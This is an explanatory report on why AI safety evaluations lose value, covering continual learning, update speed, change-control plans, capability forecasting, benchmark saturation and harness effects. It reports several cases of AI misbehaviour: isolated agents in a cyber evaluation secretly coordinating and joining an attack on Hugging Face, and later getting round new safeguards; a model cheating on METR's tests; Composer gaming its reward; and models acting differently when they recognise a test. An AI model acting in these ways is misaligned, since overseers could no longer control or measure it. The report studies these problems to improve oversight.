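The main technical obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, a model's knowledge is spread across its weights, so adjusting them to store something new tends to overwrite older knowledge. This affects safety because the same weights store what the model learned about refusing harmful requests. Researchers reported in 2024 that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can compromise its safety even when users don't intend it to. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies one possible remedy, replay, in which the model revisits earlier training data as it learns.

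The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that learns from users' reactions. CodeBot passes its safety tests but becomes less safe over six months of use, although nobody attacks it or intends the change. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it learns more about how to exploit such flaws. It also learns that people who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so it refuses less often.

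The original evaluation still describes CodeBot's starting point, but it becomes weaker evidence about the current version as learning continues. CodeBot may even forget how to do things it could do during the evaluation. Faults are also harder to correct than they are in text memory, because nobody has a reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights. The developer could restore an earlier saved version, but would lose everything useful the model had learned since.

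Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. The clearest public example of something close is Composer, a specialised model from Cursor, a company that makes programming software. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The whole process takes about five hours.

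Cursor has a commercial reason to do this. In a comparison on Composer 1.5, the new method increased the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code by 2.28 percent and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent. Cursor also makes capable models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company's later Composer 2.5 rivals GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price.

Cursor tests each version before release and keeps its weights fixed until the next version replaces it, though that period is very short. Other companies are making it easier for customers to change models themselves. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* announces a service, in public preview, that lets businesses retrain open-weight models using records of their own agents' work. The original developer's evaluation then describes a model that the business no longer uses. Wilf-Townsend considers what would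 happen if every user's copy learned separately. There would be at least as many models as users, and most of the people changing them would know much less about testing than the developer does.

### How quickly results go out of date

Suppose a system updates once a week and a full evaluation takes three weeks. By the time evaluators finish testing a version, it is about three updates behind the current one. If they immediately start testing the latest version, they won't have a newer result for another three weeks, when the version they first tested will be about six updates behind.

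For an evaluation that takes time T and a system that updates at intervals of U, a result is T/U updates old when it arrives and 2T/U when the next one replaces it. At Cursor's maximum rate the numbers become much larger:

| Time between updates | Age when a three-week evaluation ends | Age when the next evaluation ends |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 3 updates | 6 updates |
| Five hours | About 100 updates | About 200 updates |

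The developer could hold back each update until its evaluation is complete. With three evaluations running at once, it could keep releasing weekly, though every version would reach users three weeks late. This delay would be a serious drawback for a system that learns from use. Jackson and colleagues say that quick releases matter because they keep the model being trained identical or nearly identical to the one that generated the data. With a three-week delay, the developer would be training on reactions to a much older version.

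A fast-changing system needs a short test before each update and a longer one less often. The short test should compare each version with the last one to receive a full evaluation, because comparing it only with the previous version can miss a gradual decline. Suppose a model refuses 98 percent of a set of harmful requests, and each update passes if it lowers the refusal rate by no more than half a percentage point. After 20 passing updates, the rate could be 88 percent. At one update every five hours, this would take about four days. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a model developed through continual learning, likewise holds that evaluators must establish what changed relative to the starting version, as well as what the final model can do.

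### Ways to keep results useful

Evaluators could test the process that produces the updates by running it on a copy of the system, with both ordinary and hostile user data, and examining the resulting models. This evidence could apply to many versions, provided that the data in real use resembles the test data. Such a test should look for faults like two that appeared when Cursor trained Composer. The training process originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so the model learned to make broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer later began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Both faults came from the reward system, so approving one tested version wouldn't have stopped them from recurring in the next.

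Cursor caught the second fault by monitoring the system in use and seeing the rate of edits fall. Monitoring can reveal changes that no tester anticipated, and doesn't have to wait for a scheduled evaluation. But it finds a problem only after users have encountered it, and works best when the symptom is easy to count. A small decline in the quality of safety advice would be harder to notice than a fall in edits. Individual monitoring also raises privacy concerns, as Wilf-Townsend notes, especially if each user has a different version.

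Developers can use re-test triggers to decide when the old evidence is no longer enough. A new tool, wider permissions, a change in how memory is stored, or a large change in results on a short test could each require a full evaluation. Re-testing after a set number of updates or conversations is simpler, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that there is no natural number of interactions at which a learning model becomes a new version. Not every trigger has to restart the whole evaluation. Lu proposes reusing evidence about controls that evaluators have already tested rigorously, with extra checks on whatever differs. Researchers still have to establish which findings they can safely reuse.

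A developer can also limit how far the system may move from its tested state. *In-Cell Learning* proposes a way for a model to update its weights without changing the released file, and includes a proof that training can't leave a defined set of possible weights. But limiting the weights doesn't necessarily limit the model's behaviour. Any useful update must change the model's answers, and a small change to the weights might alter how it responds to a dangerous request.

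White-box methods might eventually provide a more relevant limit by checking whether the parts of the model that produce refusals still work after each update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that this could detect damage before behaviour changes and be quick enough to run on every batch of updates, but acknowledges that current methods mostly assume a fixed model. Repeated behavioural tests also have a problem, because a system that learns from its interactions may learn from the tests.

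Testing the update process and comparing every version with a fixed baseline seems the strongest combination when one company controls all the updates. The combination becomes much weaker if users' copies learn separately, because the developer never sees most of the resulting models. Oversight would then have to rely more on limiting what the copies can learn.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for medical software that changes after approval. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can instead approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again. The agency's current advice on AI devices is in *Marketing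 Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). An earlier version, from 2024, explicitly included changes that software makes automatically, which it called "continuous learning".

In a webinar on the 2024 version, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff explained the three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
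- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

Suppose a program looks for fractures in X-ray images. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner if the program still finds 95 percent of the fractures in a test set that was not used in training. The manufacturer first checks that the plan lists the change, that it followed the specified methods, and that the program met the target. If so, it records the change and releases the update. Retraining the program to look for tumours would fall outside the plan, and the manufacturer would have to work out whether it needs a new authorisation. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk,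 2025), the current guidance also covers labelling and quality-system obligations.

The FDA also has a rule that helps prevent a series of small changes from gradually lowering the standard for new devices. Some manufacturers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised, as it was before any planned changes.

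This procedure works because a medical device has a stated use, so the manufacturer can describe a useful change and choose a test for it. The developer of a general-purpose assistant that learns from its users can't list in advance what it will learn, and would have to test for abilities that nobody meant to add. Improvement can also be dangerous. A fracture detector that finds more fractures with no more false alarms is better, but an assistant that gets better at understanding code may also get better at attacking software. The assistant's plan would need upper limits on some abilities as well as minimum standards of performance.

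An authorised change plan also applies only to the version of the device that the FDA approved it with. That restriction would be hard to apply to an AI system if millions of copies were learning separately. The FDA can also refuse to authorise a plan, and without a regulator that has this power, a change plan is only a developer's promise about its own conduct. Still, the approach could work for limited changes to a general-purpose system, such as adding tools that can read a company's documents but not alter them. Any change outside the plan would trigger a full evaluation.

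### When separate agents become a group

Evaluators can be wrong about what they are testing even when the weights are fixed and the harness is approved. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cyber evaluation in which each agent was supposed to work in isolation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR cautioned that its data missed a small part of the activity and that it had relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the rest.

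The system being tested had changed from a single agent to a group. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they couldn't have reached alone. A test of one agent would therefore have understated what the group could do, though it would still be valid for an agent working alone. To learn about a group, evaluators have to test groups of different sizes and record which agents can communicate with each other, just as they record which tools a model has.

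They also have to test the isolation. After the incident, OpenAI limited communication to authorised agents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. When the company used agents to look for weaknesses in its new safeguards, the agents again found a way to communicate with each other. OpenAI says it has since added checks to detect attempts at collaboration.

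## Forecasting abilities that have not yet appeared

Evaluators can test a group of communicating agents once they have one. But developers and governments also need forecasts, because they make some decisions before the relevant models exist, such as how much security a company will need next year or whether it should start a larger training run.

### Existing and future models

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) distinguishes testing existing models from forecasting future ones. Evaluators can interact with an existing model directly, but they have to infer a future model's abilities from current models. What they can learn also depends on whether the danger comes from people misusing a model or from a misaligned model acting on its own.

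Evaluators testing an existing model for misuse have a clear standard, which is to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. They can have advantages, such as permission to fine-tune the model or access to a version without safety training, but they lose these advantages if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outperform amateurs, though perhaps not a nation state. They also think current evaluations very likely miss important threats. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With a better harness, the same model exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

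A misaligned model is harder to test because it might deliberately do badly on tests, or use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability only where people have examples to train on, and nobody has examples of a type of security flaw that people haven't discovered.

Developers also have less time to correct a bad forecast when the risk is misalignment than when it is misuse. If a dangerous ability appears unexpectedly, a thorough test before release can still prevent misuse, provided nobody steals the model first. The same test may come too late for a misaligned model, because training the model and using it inside the company could already lead to a loss of control. A developer worried about misalignment therefore needs some warning before it finishes the model.

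Under several companies' safety frameworks, developers get early warning by testing for precursor abilities, which are easier than the dangerous ability and which they expect to appear sooner. If a test finds no precursor, the developer assumes it can safely continue until the next test. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than the progress between tests, or the two may appear together because one improvement in training or elicitation produced both. More frequent testing helps only in the first case.

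### Extending a trend

The simplest forecast plots past scores against time or training compute, fits a curve, and extends it. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple power law accurately described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tasks, as long as the ratio of training text to model size stayed fixed. This challenges researchers' long-held view that such curves are unreliable for predicting task scores from compute.

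A law of this kind has the form −ln Q = A / C^α, where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and researchers estimate A and α from smaller models. Suppose accuracy is 20 percent at some level of compute and 40 percent at ten times as much. Then −ln Q falls from 1.61 to 0.92, or about 57 percent of its earlier value. If it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase, accuracy will be 59 percent at 100 times the original compute and 74 percent at 1,000 times. The calculation assumes that the developer keeps training models the same way, and it leaves out anything the developer adds after pretraining.

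We can forecast abilities as a function of time without knowing what causes them to improve. If models' time horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d days, it will be H₀ × 2^(t/d) after t days. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Later models can be used to check that rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, at 40 minutes. At the published rate, the horizon would quadruple in fourteen months, to 2 hours 40 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 4.5, although starting from a single model adds some error.

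METR had warned that this might happen. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, notes that the original paper mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months since 2024, based on only six data points. A four-month doubling time would have given a forecast of about 7.5 hours for February 2026, which is inside the interval. Continuing from 12 hours at the same rate gives about 40 hours for September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Citing *The Information*, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, in METR's November update, Astra completes tasks that take humans about a work week. Some of this agreement is probably luck, because the interval around the starting value is wide and METR has changed its tasks.

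A good record on these tasks may not extend to other work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR took its human times from a very small, unrepresentative group. METR acknowledges that it can score every task automatically, that none involves other agents, and that few penalize mistakes heavily. These objections matter more for the length in hours than for the growth rate, because the doubling time would not change if the human times were all wrong by the same factor. But the growth rate could differ on work that nobody can check automatically.

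In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored the arguments less well than people did. An overseer who relied on the time-horizon trend alone might have expected a model with a week-long horizon to do both tasks well.

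### Predicting one score from others

Forecasters can use what different tests have in common instead of extending each trend separately. They collect the results of many models on many benchmarks and look for a few underlying ability scores, such as one for general knowledge and one for programming, that explain most of the differences between models. They then fit the relationship between those scores and performance on the task they care about. To predict how a new model will do on that task, they need only its underlying scores. For a future model, they have to forecast those scores first.

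The most common version for time horizons uses a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the rule of thumb that a five-point increase in the index has corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate. A model 15 points ahead of another should therefore have a horizon eight times as long.

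Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is close to the work week reported for Astra, though the two figures may not refer to the same success rate. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the correlation may exist because Anthropic's index itself relies heavily on programming tasks for agents. If so, the method works because the index and the target measure similar things, and it would be less accurate for an ability that involves little programming.

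Naam compared the predictions with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. Models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from the index were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR defines task length by the time a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist in the same code can be up to ten times faster. Even when divided by ten, the predictions are three to four times too long. The index may predict METR's results quite well and still be a poor guide to what a model can do in a real research department.

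### Rare behaviour in small samples

Some dangerous behaviour is so rare that a test may never produce it. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each request, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n requests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n. A clean result on 1,000 requests is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3 percent. At ten million requests a day, that would mean up to 30,000 failures.

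Researchers can forecast more if they know how likely each request is to produce a particular harmful answer. They can calculate this from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in that answer, without waiting for the model to produce it. They then measure how the highest probability in a sample of requests rises as the sample grows. Suppose it is one in a million among 100 requests, one in 100,000 among 1,000, and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If the pattern continues, a million requests would include one with about a 1 percent chance of producing the harmful answer.

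The extrapolation assumes that real users send the same sort of requests as the testers did, but attackers deliberately search for requests that work. The method also forecasts the behaviour of one existing model under heavier use, so the next model would need a new sample.

### What experts expected

Experts can consider changes that no past trend includes, but there is little evidence about how accurate their forecasts are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers, concludes that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration. Between two large surveys a year apart, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Rewording a question about the same ability can shift the answers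 by 10 to 15 years, so even a 13-year change is hard to interpret.

Forecasts about AI speeding up AI research are easier to check. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main result, that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, which would imply a speed-up of roughly 1.7 times from AI alone. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

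That looks like a clear underestimate, but the outcome is uncertain. METR's overall range for the acceleration was 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain much of it. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated their own speed-up at up to 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

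The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, shows how much the assessment of a forecast depends on which outcome one checks. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration that METR found is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100, though *AI 2027* had acknowledged that such a gap was possible. Overseers who want to learn from a forecast have to decide beforehand which measurement they will judge it by.

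### How early an alarm has to sound

An overseer can use a growth rate to decide how early to act, even without a precise forecast. Suppose a developer has agreed not to pass a time horizon of 40 hours without stronger safeguards, and runs its tests every six months. To ensure that a model that passes one test cannot exceed the limit before the next, the developer can set an alarm level of L / 2^(T/d), where L is the limit, T is the time between tests and d is the doubling time.

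| Doubling time | Doublings in six months | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 0.88 | About 22 hours |
| Four months | 1.5 | About 14 hours |
| 89 days | 2.05 | Just under 10 hours |

All three rates come from METR's work. The slowest is the seven-month doubling time in its 2025 paper, taken as 207 days. Newsroom America reports a four-month rate on METR's chart before the November update. Faisal reports 3.6 months for the update itself, which would put the alarm at about 12.6 hours. The 89-day figure comes from METR (2026), which re-estimated its horizons in January with more and longer tasks.

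The rates differ mainly because they cover different periods. In the January estimates, the doubling time was 196 days from 2019 onwards, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of progress had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. These models brought a single jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several other curves fitted each measure almost as well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise rate.

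The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's old tasks, it was 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR had also measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of compute. A developer that bases its alarm on the slower rate before seeing the slowdown is taking a risk, because at an 89-day doubling time, time horizons would grow from just under 22 hours to more than 40 in less than three months.

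The table also assumes an instant, exact test and an immediate response. If the evaluation takes three weeks and the safeguards take another two months, the developer has to add both delays to T. With a four-month doubling time, the alarm level then drops from 14 hours to about nine.

Measurement error lowers the alarm threshold further. Claude Opus 4.6, estimated at 12 hours, would not have set off an alarm at 14, although its interval extended well past 40. The top of that interval was 5.5 times the central estimate, so a developer who wanted to keep the top below 14 hours would have to act at an estimate of about 2.6 hours. If developers find such an early alarm impractical, they need more precise or more frequent tests. An alarm at half the limit, for instance, requires a test at least once per doubling time, before allowing for any delay.

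The agreement also has to state the success rate and the models it covers. In METR's 2025 paper, horizons at 80 percent success were about a fifth as long as those at 50 percent, so a 40-hour limit at 50 percent is roughly an eight-hour limit at 80 percent. If the tests cover only released models, the limit won't apply to the stronger ones a company is already using internally. METR's figure for Anthropic's acceleration was higher than the 1.7 in the company's system card because METR included models Anthropic hadn't released.

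### Perplexity as a signal

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed a different early signal, perplexity, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm is the prediction loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a geometric average probability of 37 percent, and a loss of 0.76 to 47 percent.

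Pachocki argues that pretraining produces most of a model's underlying intelligence, and that later steps such as reinforcement learning bring it out for particular purposes. OpenAI had tracked the loss internally for years, and published the levels at which new abilities appeared:

| Prediction loss | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
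| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A later upgrade | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Unknown |

Pachocki emphasises that nobody could clearly have predicted which abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more between 0.68 and 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He therefore proposes common limits, set partly by perplexity, that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he named no first limit and no date.

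The most serious objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model, released almost three years afterward, was far more capable. Most of the improvement came from reasoning and other training after pretraining, so an alarm based on perplexity would not have gone off. Pachocki lists this weakness himself.

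Scores also change with the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one tokenizer divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the passage's length in bytes removes this difference. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that companies may have to report their results that way. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's models, at a loss of 0.819, because they use the same tokenizer and OpenAI gave Microsoft access to the same test data.

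That data also matters. Free Press Journal reports that it comes from OpenAI's internal codebase, which other companies can't normally use and which may be a poor measure of a model's grasp of biology, for example. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that it's possible and that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

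It is also hard to tell whether a given fall in loss is a large or a modest improvement, because part of any text is unpredictable and nobody knows how much. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44 percent of the avoidable error if the lowest achievable loss on this data were 0.60, but only 15 percent if it were 0.30.

Mowshowitz also questions whether lower perplexity caused the jump in mathematics, since many things were improving at the same time. An alarm needs only a reliable correlation, not a causal link, but four levels from one company are weak evidence of such a correlation. Perplexity seems useful as a sign that pretraining has changed enough to justify new tests, but an unchanged score is a much weaker reason to believe that a model is safe.

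### Testing without a fixed list

Forecasting a particular ability from a trend requires earlier measurements of that ability. Forecasters could extrapolate scores on mathematics tests because somebody had written the tests and run them on older models. They have no such data for an ability that nobody has thought to measure. A broad index or perplexity can show that a model has improved overall, but not what it has become able to do. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genomic data, which might find biological threats that people miss. If the people choosing the tests haven't imagined such a threat, their forecasts won't include it.

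Open-ended exploratory testing is a partial answer. Evaluators give people with varied expertise a good harness, plenty of time and no fixed list of tasks, and ask them to look for anything unexpected the model does. When they find something, they turn it into a repeatable test and run it on older models. The results show whether the ability is new or earlier testers overlooked it, and give forecasters their first data for a trend.

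OpenAI came close to this by giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. Nobody had solved the problems, so no answer key limited what the models could show, and the company noticed the jump in ability when it came. But mathematicians had already supplied the problems and could check the proofs. Explorers have a harder job in fields where nobody has listed the open problems or where confirming a result would itself be dangerous.

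The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories agree to carry out evaluations that include open-ended testing, which aims to find unexpected behaviours, the limits of a model's abilities, and emergent properties. This kind of commitment can survive changes in architecture because it doesn't depend on a list of known abilities. However, a developer could easily meet it superficially, for example by using the model casually for an afternoon.

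A regulator could ask for evidence of how thoroughly the testers had searched. The Good–Turing estimate, a simple statistical tool, estimates the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind by using the share of findings so far that are the only examples of their kind. If testers record 200 unexpected behaviours and 12 are the only examples of their kind, that chance is about 6 percent. If 80 are, it is 40 percent, and the testers should continue. The estimate holds only while the same sort of people search the same model in the same way, so a low figure from a team of programmers wouldn't rule out new kinds of behaviour that a team of chemists might find.

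The overseer's warning margin also has to include the time that exploration takes. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if major abilities appear in the late 2020s, and they recommend monitoring that can detect sudden breaks as well as extrapolate trends. A marked fall in perplexity could be one reason to begin a new round of exploration. That round can take place between training and release when the concern is misuse, but when the concern is misalignment it has to start on versions saved during training, before the developer uses the finished model internally.

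## Designing tests that stay informative

Once testers have turned an unexpected behaviour into a repeatable test, they can run it on every later model. But a test that never changes usually becomes less informative. Models may improve until nearly all of them pass. The score may also depend more on the harness or the marking than on the model, and a model that recognises the test may not behave as it would in real use.

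### When models reach the top score

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5 percent when Epoch launched the set in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 98 percent and describes the tier as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to show further progress.

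The first score comes from the original 50 problems, and the second from a corrected set of 43 that Epoch released in June 2026, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Errors can lower scores, because a model gets no credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong, but they can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model could still have scored 58 percent. Without the correction, scores might have levelled off well below 100 percent, and evaluators could have mistaken faults in the test for a limit on the models.

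METR's time-horizon tests have a similar problem because they include too few long tasks. In the set introduced in January 2026, only 5 of 228 tasks take a skilled person 16 hours or more. If a model completes three of those five, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, even if the five are a fair sample. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

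Saturation matters for safety because developers have often justified a release by pointing to low scores. In 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described the argument that a model that can't pass a biology quiz presumably can't help someone build a biological weapon. Once a model passes, this argument no longer works. The model may still be harmless, since building a weapon takes much more than quiz answers, but the developer needs another reason to think so. Scores can rise quickly. Lab-Bench, a biology test, came out in July 2024, and by September an OpenAI model scored 75 percent on correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79 percent for human experts who had internet access.

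The argument is more convincing when a model is well within a test's range. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models, partly because the model had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The judgment also relied on the model having no changes to its architecture, training incentives or available tools that would significantly affect risk. A model with the same horizon and a new architecture would therefore have needed a new assessment.

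A harder test can restore some of the lost information. Simon Willison, a software developer, lists Astra's results on two cyber tests. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent, and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, where Sol scored 30.3 percent. Evaluators can therefore still use ExploitGym to compare models. But it would be hard to argue that a model that succeeds on two-fifths of the harder test is too weak to be dangerous. For a release decision, the score that matters is the one at which that argument stops being plausible, which may be far below 100 percent.

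### How the harness and the marking change the result

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two scores for the same model on 3 September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 percent for about $26,000 with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent for about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests in an opaque form and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

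The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

News outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for Sol. But Sol had used the Standard harness, and when both models use it, the gain is about 55 points instead of 92. OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness understated Sol's ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level. With retained reasoning and condensed conversations, Sol completed all six levels.

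Astra's score with the Standard harness allows a fairer comparison between companies, and its score with the adapter gives a better idea of what a customer with OpenAI's tools can achieve. For a dangerous ability, the higher score matters more, because an attacker will use whichever harness works best.

The marking can matter just as much. When METR (2026) tested Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. METR also tried two other ways of counting these runs, and R&D World gives the results:

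| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon at 50 percent success |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a larger difference than a year of progress would produce at any of METR's estimated growth rates.

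To see how the gap arises, suppose a model attempts ten 20-hour tasks, completes two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure and 70 percent if it counts as success. Excluding the cheating runs leaves two successes in five, or 40 percent. Only counting cheating as success puts the model's horizon above 20 hours. Excluding the cheating runs also removes half the data, and with Sol it removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which evaluators most needed.

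Counting cheating as failure measures how often a model does the work as intended, but it understates ability if the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as success can overstate ability, because the model may be unable to do the task without cheating. Cheating can also be evidence of a dangerous ability, since a model that finds a flaw in the marking software might find one in a monitor. Evaluators should therefore publish the cheating rate and the score under each rule.

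### When a model recognises the test

Many people worry that a model will behave well in a test and badly elsewhere, and some evidence supports them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal features of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then misbehaved more and was less likely to mention that it was being tested.

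OpenAI found a difference in the other direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that encounter a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. For each of six models, they compared the success rate in a safety test with the success rate on comparable decisions in production, meaning real use. The difference is the model's eval-production gap.

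Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that six models all did worse on a test of whether agents respect warnings than in production cases, which came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they might be in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of production cases.

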